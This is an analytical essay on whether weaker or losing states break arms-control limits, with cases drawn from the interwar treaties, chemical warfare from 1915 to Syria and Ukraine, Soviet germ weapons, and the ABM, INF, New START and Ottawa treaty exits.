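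Three other defeated states, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, were weaker than Germany, and Hungary, which had lost about two-thirds of its territory, had at least as much cause for resentment. Hungary did cheat secretly, and in January 1928 Austrian customs officers found five railway wagons of machine-gun parts on their way there from Italy under a false description. But Hungary did not openly reject its limits until Germany had shown that it was safe to do so, which suggests that weakness and resentment of imposed terms were not enough to make a state break out. Austria brought back compulsory service in 1936, a year after Germany, and Hungary and Bulgaria obtained their neighbours' consent to rearm in 1938.

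These states lacked the industry to equip a large army in secret and could not hope to resist their neighbours if caught. Their weakness limited how much they could cheat and probably made them more cautious. They may also have cheated more than the record shows, because Britain and France had less reason to look for violations by states that could not threaten them. But Hungary and Bulgaria entered the Second World War with poorly equipped armies, so they probably had not evaded their limits on the German scale.

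Turkey, the other defeated power, got its way more openly. It fought the terms the Allies had tried to impose in 1920 and won a milder treaty in 1923. That treaty still barred it from fortifying the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, so in 1936 it asked for a conference and negotiated an end to the restriction. A dissatisfied state may prefer a legal way out if others will offer one.

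### Naval limits among the victors

The naval treaties provide a useful comparison because no victor imposed them on a defeated enemy. At Washington in 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, as the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* records. They also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000 tons. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for smaller warships, but France and Italy did not join it.

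Several navies built ships heavier than the rules allowed. The table compares the limits with the ships' approximate actual weights. It uses standard displacement, the treaties' measure of a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel.

| Ships | Country | Limit (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, aircraft carriers | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
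| *Myōkō* class, cruisers | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| *Zara* class, cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| *Littorio* class, battleships | Italy | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

The American navy justified its overweight carriers by a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, though it is doubtful that the clause applied to new ships. Its first heavy cruisers under the treaty were about 900 tons below the limit. Britain's battleships and cruisers of the 1920s also complied with the rules. Most of the clear breaches came from countries with the smaller shares, which supports the idea that laggards are less restrained. But the excesses were fairly small, and some began when designers misjudged how much a ship would weigh.

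Germany followed the same pattern under its separate limits. In the late 1920s it began building the first of three "pocket battleships", small but heavily armed ships. They exceeded the 10,000 tons that the Versailles treaty allowed, as Koch and colleagues say. The first weighed about 10,600 tons and the last roughly 12,000. The U.S. State Department incorrectly describes them as keeping within the limit.

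Japan escaped the limits mainly by legal means. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal, and both treaties lapsed for all their members on 31 December 1936. Japan also walked out of the conference that was drafting a replacement. When it began work in 1937 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, it broke no treaty. Britain, the United States and France had agreed in 1936 to keep the 35,000-ton limit. They did not know the ship's true size, but they suspected that Japan had exceeded the limit. They asked Japan for information, received none, and raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. The leaders relaxed their restraint because the laggard had abandoned its own, much as enemies in wartime copied each other's violations.

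Japan was neither weak nor losing when it gave notice. It had seized Manchuria three years earlier, and the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed. The London treaty had also given Japan better terms than the Washington one, allowing it about 70 percent of the American tonnage in destroyers and the same tonnage as the United States in submarines. Its leaders objected most to being ranked permanently below Britain and the United States. They also had some reason to worry about American shipbuilding, since Congress had voted in 1934 to build up to the treaty limits. But American industry was so much larger that Japan could expect to fall further behind without any limits. In 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70 percent.

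France's example suggests that a low ratio was not enough to drive a country out of the naval treaties. France had little more than a third of the British allowance and disliked its ratio, yet it joined the replacement treaty in 1936. It wanted Britain's help against Germany and, unlike Japan, Germany and Italy, had no plans to expand by force.

The record of these years is consistent with the claim that a laggard is more likely to abandon restraint, provided it is also dissatisfied and strong enough to gain by breaking the limits. It is much weaker evidence that being behind is the cause. Defeat left Germany with a small army, imposed terms and deep resentment all at once, so we cannot tell from its history alone how much each contributed. Japan resented its position without having lost a war or signed under threat of invasion. Hungary had grievances and imposed terms but lacked the power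 to act on them.

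## Who used chemical weapons first, and against whom

Germany had secretly tested poison gas at Tomka, but it did not use gas against the Allied armies even when it was losing the Second World War. Many states had gas and went to war without using it. A list of violators would leave out these cases, so the full history of chemical weapons is a better test of whether desperate laggards abandon restraint.

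States have rarely used gas against each other. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (Allison and Herzog 2019) checked Morrow and Hyeran Jo's records of wars between states from 1900 to 1990 and found confirmed chemical attacks in only four of those wars.

| First user and victim | Rules in force | Stronger overall | Ahead in chemistry | First user's position | Could the victim reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
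| Germany against France and its allies, 1915 | Hague declaration of 1899 | The Allies together, though not France alone | Germany | Stalemate | Only after five months |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935 | Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Italy | Italy | Invading, but briefly halted | No |
| Japan against China, from 1937 | Older Hague rules only | Japan | Japan | Mostly advancing | Hardly at all |
| Iraq against Iran, from 1983 | Geneva Protocol | Iran in population, Iraq in equipment | Iraq | On the defensive | Not for years, if ever |

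### Four decisions to use gas

The German attack at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915 was the first large-scale use of lethal gas, although both France and Germany had tried irritants earlier. The Hague declaration banned "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). German troops instead released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French and Algerian lines, so Germany could claim it had obeyed the letter of the declaration.

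Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and wanted to break the deadlock on the Western Front. Some of its commanders objected that the enemy would copy the use of gas, and that the wind usually blew towards the German side. Britain responded with chlorine at Loos in September 1915, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group. The group puts gas casualties for the whole war at about 1.24 million, including some 88,500 deaths.

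The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but left states free to make and store them. Most of the great powers reserved the right to reply in kind, and did not consider themselves bound by it towards states that had not joined, as Carnegie Council's *The rise and fall and rise of chemical weapons* explains. Neither exception covered Italy's use of gas against Ethiopia, which had joined the protocol and had no gas. Italy called its attacks a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities.

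Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas in December 1935, after an Ethiopian counter-offensive had halted the invasion. Italy was much stronger than Ethiopia, but it had temporarily lost ground, which may have affected the timing. It kept using gas after its advance resumed. According to Soviet estimates cited by the Carnegie Council, chemical weapons caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties.

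Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. In China, it began with irritants and later used mustard gas and lewisite, both of which blister the skin. Chinese troops had few masks and almost no gas of their own. Japan was usually advancing when it used gas, though its soldiers also used it to hold off a Chinese attack at Yichang in 1941.

Japan hardly used gas against American forces, even while it was losing one Pacific island after another. The United States had large stocks, and President Roosevelt had threatened in 1942 to retaliate if Japan went on using gas. Neither a general contempt for the rules nor fear of defeat can explain why Japan treated China and the United States so differently.

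Iraq is the closest example of a desperate laggard. It had invaded Iran in 1980, but by mid-1982 Iran had driven it back and carried the war into Iraq. Iran had about three times as many people and attacked in massed waves of infantry. Iraq used foreign equipment and ingredients to build a chemical arsenal that Iran could not match. Morrow and Jo record Iranian use as well, but only in 1987, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Iraq kept using chemical weapons after its position improved, including nerve agents in its successful offensives of 1988.

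Of the four states that used chemical weapons first, only Iraq was a hard-pressed defender. Germany was a technological leader trying to end a stalemate, and Italy and Japan were stronger states invading weaker ones. All four were ahead of their victims in chemistry, and none of the victims could retaliate with chemical weapons for at least several months. The victim's inability to retaliate therefore fits the cases better than the user's weakness does.

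Fear of retaliation in kind cannot fully explain when states use gas, because they have often spared enemies that had none. The Soviet Union had large chemical stocks when it attacked Finland in 1939, and its troops were soon stuck in front of fortified lines, but there is no confirmed case of its using gas there. Allison and Herzog argue that military usefulness also matters. Gas works best on people who are crowded together, unable to move and poorly protected. It also drifts with the wind and can keep the attacker's own troops out of the ground they want to take. It was much better suited to the trenches of the First World War and the Iran-Iraq War than to fast campaigns with tanks and aircraft.

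### Losing states that held back

Nazi Germany is the most important case of non-use. A German chemist discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and German factories had made about 12,000 tons of it by the end of the war. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know tabun existed. Germany was ahead in this technology while it was losing the war, and its government had little respect for the laws of war. If defeat alone made states drop their restraints, we would expect Germany to have used nerve agents in 1944 or 1945.

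The usual explanation is deterrence. Allison and Herzog quote General Hermann Ochsner, the commander of Germany's chemical troops, on the decision not to use gas against the Normandy landings. He later wrote that Allied air superiority had become so great that starting gas warfare might have had "incalculable consequences for our homeland". Allied bombers could have dropped older gases, such as mustard gas, on almost any German city. German leaders may also have feared that the Allies would retaliate with nerve agents. According to post-war testimony, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too.

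Deterrence explains German restraint less convincingly in the last months of the war, when Allied bombing had wrecked most large German cities and the regime was about to fall. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that some of Hitler's associates wanted to use tabun then. But Germany had few aircraft to deliver it, and its armies were retreating through their own country. Practical obstacles may have mattered more in 1945 than in Normandy, where the Allied troops on the beaches were an unusually good target for gas.

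Some historians give more weight to the moral norm against gas, or to Hitler's experience of a gas attack in 1918. A regime that murdered people in gas chambers is unlikely to have had a moral objection to gas itself, but a narrower norm against armies using it on each other could still have had an indirect effect. If German officers disliked the weapon and never planned seriously for it, they would have found it hard to start using it in a crisis. The result would look the same as deterrence, and both the norm and deterrence may have contributed.

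Iraq also refrained from using chemical weapons in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. It had used gas freely against Iran and its own Kurdish population, but not against enemies who could have destroyed its government. The ground war lasted only four days, so Iraqi commanders may also have had little chance to use gas.

Desperation can still make a state willing to use gas. In 1940 Britain, which had ratified the Geneva Protocol, planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. The invasion never came, so this case does not appear in a list of users. But states that were winning considered gas too. Churchill asked his military chiefs in 1944 to study a gas attack on German cities, and American planners looked at using gas against Japan in 1945.

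### A statistical dispute over a handful of wars

In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar used statistics to study why states had largely stopped using gas. They compared deterrence with the strength of the norm against chemical weapons, and concluded that norms better explained non-use among states that had such weapons. They counted 222 cases of chemical weapons use in wars between states.

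Allison and Herzog replied that this number came from a misreading. Morrow and Jo examined 222 directed dyads, each covering one state's conduct towards one enemy in one war. They recorded no violation in 173 of them and lacked the evidence to judge 17 more. Three had only minor violations, and the remaining 29 were above the threshold that Kovačević and colleagues had set.

Six of those 29 were not confirmed chemical attacks. Three concerned exploding or expanding bullets, and two concerned biological weapons. The sixth was a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union in 1945, but according to the history that Morrow and Jo cited for it, Germany did not use gas. Of the remaining 23, 18 are from the First World War, three are from Ethiopia and China, and two are from the Iran-Iraq War.

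The 18 dyads from the First World War also represent fewer than 18 separate decisions. Once Germany had decided to use gas against France, using it against Britain was a much smaller step, and the Allies were replying to an attack. Allison and Herzog therefore count only the first use by each belligerent in a conflict. They also object to the assumption that every state with gas would use it unless a norm or a threat held it back, since many may have preferred other weapons.

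Kovačević and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe their measures of the norm as experimental and propose case studies and a later extension to civil wars. Neither step would fix the count of 222, but the norm may still have mattered. Allison and Herzog claim that the statistics do not show that it did, and they accept that the reasons for restraint probably differed from case to case.

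There are also too few cases in these data to answer the question about laggards. There were only four independent decisions to start chemical warfare, and their classification is debatable. Two first users were weaker overall if one compares Germany with all its enemies and Iraq with Iran by population, but none were if one compares Germany with France alone and Iraq with Iran by equipment.

Even the pattern that fits best, that states used gas on victims who had none, could be a coincidence. Suppose that roughly four out of five possible victims have no gas. Four states choosing victims at random would then all choose ones without gas 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The evidence that victims' helplessness matters is stronger than this only because the same states treated different enemies differently. Japan used gas on China but hardly on the United States, and Iraq used it on Iran but not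 on the coalition of 1991.

### A poor man's atomic bomb?

A popular theory about who acquires chemical and biological weapons also assumes that laggards turn to forbidden weapons. In the 1980s American officials often called these weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap substitute for states that could not build a nuclear one. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said in 1990 that 23 foreign countries had confirmed or suspected chemical programmes.

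Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, finds that such estimates were much too high. Libya, for example, had long been suspected of having a biological weapons programme, but British and American experts who inspected the country after 2003 found that it had none. The history of chemical weapons also fits the theory badly. Germany, France and Britain developed them first because they had large chemical industries, and then helped other industrial countries start programmes.

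If the theory is right, countries seeking nuclear weapons should be more likely than others to start chemical or biological programmes, and countries that have nuclear weapons should be less likely to. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang tested this in 2014 with data from 1945 to 2000. Having nuclear weapons appeared to cut a country's yearly chance of starting a chemical or biological programme almost to zero, and they concluded that the theory was largely correct.

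Poor Toulabi shows that this result is misleading. Most nuclear powers already had chemical weapons when they built their first atomic bomb, and many kept both for years afterwards. A country cannot start a programme it already has, so these countries had dropped out of the calculation before nuclear weapons could have any effect. The data file behind the analysis also differed from Horowitz and Narang's published tables, with different dates for seven countries and missing programmes in another seven.

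Poor Toulabi then repeated the test with a new dataset. Neither having nor seeking nuclear weapons significantly affected whether a country started a chemical programme, and neither did income per head. One result favoured the theory, as countries seeking nuclear weapons were about 2.6 times as likely as others to start a biological programme in the simplest version of the analysis. The effect was smaller and no longer significant after adjusting for wealth, alliances and other factors.

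Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, owning or using chemical weapons, were about 91 percent less likely to start a chemical weapons programme. This could be because the treaty works, or because states that didn't want chemical weapons were more likely to join. All these estimates depend on a few dozen programmes at most. They don't support the idea that states behind in nuclear technology turn to chemical weapons instead, but a modest effect could easily go undetected.

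### Syria used gas in retreat and on the attack

Since 1945, most chemical attacks have taken place within countries rather than between them. Allison and Herzog suggest that rebels and civilians are easier targets than armies because they seldom have protective equipment and civilians usually stay in one place. Rebels and civilians can also rarely retaliate with chemical weapons.

Researchers have dated and located hundreds of chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, so their timing can be compared with the government's military fortunes. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Schneider and Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. They accepted 336 of them, and attributed about 98 percent of these to the government of Bashar al-Assad and the rest to the Islamic State group. GPPi's *The Scale and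 Logic of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* gives a later total of 349.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that August brought it close to war with the United States. It gave up its declared stocks and turned to chlorine, which is easy to buy because water treatment plants need it. About 90 percent of the attacks came after August 2013, so most of them violated a treaty Syria had joined.

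The Syrian government's chemical attacks rose and fell with its main military campaigns, whether it was winning or losing. The first large wave of chlorine attacks came in spring 2014, when its forces were struggling to stop a rebel offensive in Hama. Another came during its retreat from Idlib province in 2015. But attacks also peaked in 2016, when it was recapturing Aleppo, and in early 2018, when it was defeating the last large rebel enclave near Damascus.

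The government's retreat from Idlib suggests that losing ground increased its use of gas. Schneider and Lütkefend count 58 chlorine attacks there between March and June 2015, or more than 14 a month. In the rest of the period they studied, the average for the whole country was fewer than five a month. Some of the difference may come from better reporting, since witnesses in the north-west could carry evidence across the border to Turkey. The average also includes many quiet months, so comparing Idlib with it exaggerates the difference between the government's retreat and its offensives.

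Only three of the 58 attacks in Idlib hit places on the front line, and 25 hit places at least four settlements behind it, so they do not look like a last attempt to stop the rebels. While rebels besieged up to 150 government fighters in a hospital near Jisr al-Shughur, helicopters dropped chlorine on villages five and six settlements from the fighting. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the government was punishing civilians for supporting the rebels and trying to drive those civilians out of rebel territory, a method it also used when it was winning.

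In the 2018 campaign near Damascus, the Syrian government was close to victory and used gas to hasten it. Local rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles but only 19 chlorine attacks. One of these killed at least 43 people in Douma on 7 April, and the rebels there agreed to surrender within hours. *The Rationale* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) points out that people sheltered from shells in basements, where chlorine collects because it is heavier than air. A small amount of gas could therefore make a much larger conventional bombardment more frightening.

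Kasapoğlu (2019), in *Beyond Obama's red lines*, puts more emphasis on the battlefield. He writes that Syrian planners treated chemical weapons as tactical arms, while foreign intelligence services had expected them to keep these as a last resort. The two accounts differ about the main target, but both describe gas as a routine weapon. There was no confirmed chemical attack when Assad's government collapsed in late 2024, though its army fell apart so quickly that it may not have been able to carry one out.

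### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has brought chemical agents back into a war between states. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, confirmed that CS, a common tear gas, had been used in Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators, helped by the OPCW, have since blamed Russian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

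The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. This supports the investigation, but the finding that Russia was responsible is Ukraine's own. Russia's envoy said that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated social media post. Russia also accuses Ukrainian forces of using toxic chemicals, according to *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

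The report concerns a single attack in 2024. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). No international body has confirmed a total on that scale. If even a small part of it is accurate, Russia has used tear gas routinely in trench warfare, where it can force soldiers from their dugouts into the open.

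Russia is the stronger state and has been slowly gaining ground, so weakness and impending defeat are poor explanations for its use of tear gas. A long war of attrition along fairly static lines is a better explanation, as it was in 1915. The victim's inability to retaliate in kind explains less here than it did in Ethiopia or China, because tear gas is easy to make. But Ukraine depends on foreign governments that condemn the use of tear gas, so it could lose more than Russia by using it openly.

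## Secret violation, open withdrawal and refusal to sign since 1945

Russia denies using tear gas as a weapon in Ukraine and remains a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids such use. The United States wanted missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited, so it gave six months' notice and withdrew. If Ukraine's evidence of tear gas use is sound, both governments avoided a treaty limit, but a count of violations would include only Russia. Such a count is misleading if weaker states usually violate treaties secretly while stronger ones withdraw or never join.

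### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. The United States had announced in November 1969 that it would end its programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next three years. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and signed it in April 1972, months after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their programme. That programme became illegal when the convention came into force in March 1975.

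The Soviet biological weapons program was by far the largest any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The bombers meant to carry the agents could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. The risk of detection was low because the two superpowers had removed on-site inspections from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention.

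The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program partly because it was behind in biology. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology was still far behind in the early 1970s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, feared that genetic engineering would widen the gap. He persuaded the leadership that the Americans would probably use the new methods to make deadlier germs. Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. They say he remarked, perhaps apocryphally, that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

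In the 1960s, backwardness had instead been a reason to stop. The programme had achieved so little that military commanders considered closing it, and many of them thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. A laggard may give up a weapon because it is bad at making one, then change its mind when a new technique offers a way to catch up.

Moscow's beliefs about the United States are less clear. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still secretly developing germ weapons. The leader of a Soviet delegation that visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had made matters worse by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to feed Moscow false reports of a covert American programme.

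Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that these false reports did not affect the decision. The reports also don't appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, though papers from so much later might not record why leaders acted in 1971. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told everyone else. If the people who made the decision thought the Americans were cheating, they believed they were keeping up with a rival. The documents that might settle this are still secret.

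In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. Secrecy made the accident worse, because local doctors did not know what they were treating. The leak is weaker evidence that laggards are careless, since accidents in the American programme had also killed three of its workers while the programme was still legal. But no American accident killed nearly as many members of the public.

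### A radar too big to hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. Its American supporters reasoned that neither side would strike first if both remained vulnerable to retaliation. Because large radars take years to build and could guide a nationwide defence, the treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward.

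In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. One of its buildings was to be 270 feet high. Koch and colleagues report that Soviet officials had expected the Americans to find it quickly and to treat it as a minor technical breach. For several years, Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites.

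Former officials say that permafrost would have made it expensive to build at Norilsk, a legal site in the far north. The US Defense Department suspected that the radar was meant to support a nationwide missile defence, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it was poorly suited to that. If the former officials are right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save money and trouble, which a state can do without being behind, and it had about as many nuclear weapons as the United States.

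The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of breaking the same rule with new radars in Greenland and England. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars the treaty had allowed to stay. No court ruled on either complaint, so a count of violations depends partly on whose reading of a treaty one accepts.

Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and his foreign minister admitted the next month that it was a clear violation. The Soviet Union also began destroying its germ weapons at about this time, but Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, even though American and British officials raised it with his government as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. The country was falling behind quickly in these years, as its economy failed and its alliance broke up, but on the whole it accepted more restraint. Gorbachev wanted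 better relations with the West and lower military spending, and a declining state may value relief from a race more than another chance to win it.

### Two American exits

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, which ended six months later. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Two days after the treaty lapsed, work began in Alaska on silos for a new missile defence. The withdrawal allowed the United States to deploy this defence without violating the treaty.

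No state was close to the United States in military power when it left the ABM Treaty, so the leader dropped a restraint without pressure from a close rival. Russia called the decision a mistake but could do little about it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the two countries signed a treaty reducing their long-range nuclear forces soon afterwards, although many people had expected a new arms race. Russia did abandon an earlier agreement, START II, the day after the ABM Treaty ended. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American exit. Dodge argues that Russia builds weapons for its own political purposes whatever the United States does, in which case the exit was a convenient excuse.

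The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the US government announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia later deployed the missile, and by the end of 2018 the other members of NATO agreed that Russia was in violation. Russia said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres. It also complained that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could fire banned cruise missiles.

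The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of the same general type as those in Romania. The test gave Russia's complaint some support, but it does not show that the United States broke the treaty before leaving it.

Russia therefore cheated first, and for years the United States kept to a limit that Russia was ignoring. Russia had some reason to feel disadvantaged, since its conventional forces were weaker than NATO's and several countries near its borders were free to build the missiles it had agreed to give up. The United States withdrew partly in response to the cheating, but President Trump also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of such missiles. The United States was the laggard in that class of weapon because it had none. Counting only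 violations would therefore leave out a case in which a laggard abandoned the limit by openly withdrawing.

### No limits on the largest nuclear arsenals

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty because of Western support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States called the step invalid, then responded by withholding information of its own. Russia acted as openly as if it had withdrawn, but it did not follow the treaty's exit procedure.

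New START expired in February 2026. Chatham House (2026) notes that for the first time in more than 50 years, the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their strategic nuclear weapons, while China's arsenal is estimated to have doubled between 2020 and 2025. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Dodge opposed this, arguing that only the United States would keep them. Caballero-Anthony (2026), in *A World Rearmed*, wrote in June that no great power showed interest in new constraints. The leader, the close second and the fast-growing laggard are now all free of limits, without having had to break a treaty.

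### Weaker states that left the landmine ban

Weaker states also leave treaties openly. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which go on killing civilians long after a war. Five European states that border Russia have left the convention.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
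| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their troops free to use any weapon that might help defend their territory. The Finnish government gave similar reasons when it announced its plans two weeks later. Russia has never joined the convention and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine.

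These states fit the idea that weaker states find restraint harder to maintain. Mines are cheap and slow down an invader, so they are more useful to a small defender than to a large attacker. But the five countries were just as small when they joined. Their estimate of the danger changed after Russia invaded a neighbour and used weapons that the five had given up. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention, so the danger did not make leaving inevitable.

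They also risked little by leaving, because their most powerful ally, the United States, is not a member of the convention and was unlikely to punish them. North Korea, by contrast, had few friends when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and it had already been violating the treaty in secret. A study that treats secret violation and withdrawal as alternatives would therefore misclassify the case.

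A weak state may also threaten to withdraw as a way to gain leverage. Iran has warned several times that it might leave the NPT, as the treaty permits. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) describes this as an attempt to stop Britain, France and Germany from triggering the return of United Nations sanctions. The attempt failed. Open withdrawal is therefore not limited to strong states, as Japan had already shown by leaving the naval treaties in 1936. But the United States could leave the ABM Treaty without anyone's protection or approval, and few of these states could do the same.

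### Who stays out, and who writes the terms

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the bans on landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. None of the states with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting them. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later. The United States still has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so a state can keep to a limit it has refused to ratify.

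Smaller states may stay out of arms control agreements because they have a major power as a rival. The political scientist Tobias Risse makes this case in an article summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*. Risse argues that major powers can shape negotiations so that the limits fall more heavily on their rivals than on themselves. A smaller rival therefore expects to give up more than it gains. Rival major powers have more to lose from limits on their own weapons, but also more to gain from limits on each other's. Using a new measure of support for arms control, Risse found that rivalry with a major power was associated with lower support among smaller states, but made no substantial difference among major powers.

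This is the best evidence in this period that being the weaker side makes a state less willing to accept restraint. But it concerns support for agreements, and a state that opposes a treaty may still comply with it after joining. A smaller state may also simply be turning down a bad bargain, and the explanation has little to do with desperation or a taste for risk.

Research on Europe supports the claim that the stronger side usually sets the terms. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 29 agreements since 1918 that limited rivals' non-nuclear forces. The stronger side accepted a reduction in its relative power in only seven of them. It was most likely to do so when it was short of resources, saw little danger around it and thought the existing military balance unstable. Most of the other agreements preserved the existing balance of forces or front line,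 and limits of that kind constrain a laggard more than a leader.

### Why some European agreements lasted

Lippert also compares 22 of Europe's agreements on non-nuclear or medium-range weapons to see which conditions were associated with success. Lippert scores each agreement mainly on how long it lasted and whether its members later fought each other, and rates thirteen as full successes, four as complete failures and five as in between.

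Agreements between rival great powers worked well when they barred forces from a small area, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic or the Turkish Straits. They worked less well when they limited whole national arsenals without giving an outside body real authority to monitor or enforce the terms, as with the naval treaties of the 1930s, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Among states that were not great-power rivals, agreements with a strong outside body usually lasted.

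The method has clear limits. The ceasefire agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had the same combination of conditions, but only the one for Ukraine failed. The INF Treaty lasted more than thirty years and eliminated a whole class of missiles, so classing it as a disappointment is debatable. Lippert did not include the members' relative strength among the conditions, so the comparison cannot show whether laggards were more likely to cause a failure. It does suggest that an agreement's design matters regardless of who is ahead.

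The CFE Treaty is also a useful test of how a member behaves after falling behind. It set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and most of its members later joined NATO, leaving Russia with limits designed for a balance that no longer existed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in 2023. Falling behind gave it a grievance, but it stayed in the treaty through the 1990s, when its army was weakest, and acted once it had begun to recover. German violations of the Versailles treaty also grew as Germany became stronger.

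### Whether dictatorships cheat more

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, attributes the whole record to the type of government instead. Koch and colleagues, writing for the institute, conclude that authoritarian governments are more likely to violate agreements because they are secretive and unaccountable and have little respect for law. Dodge goes further, writing that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient.

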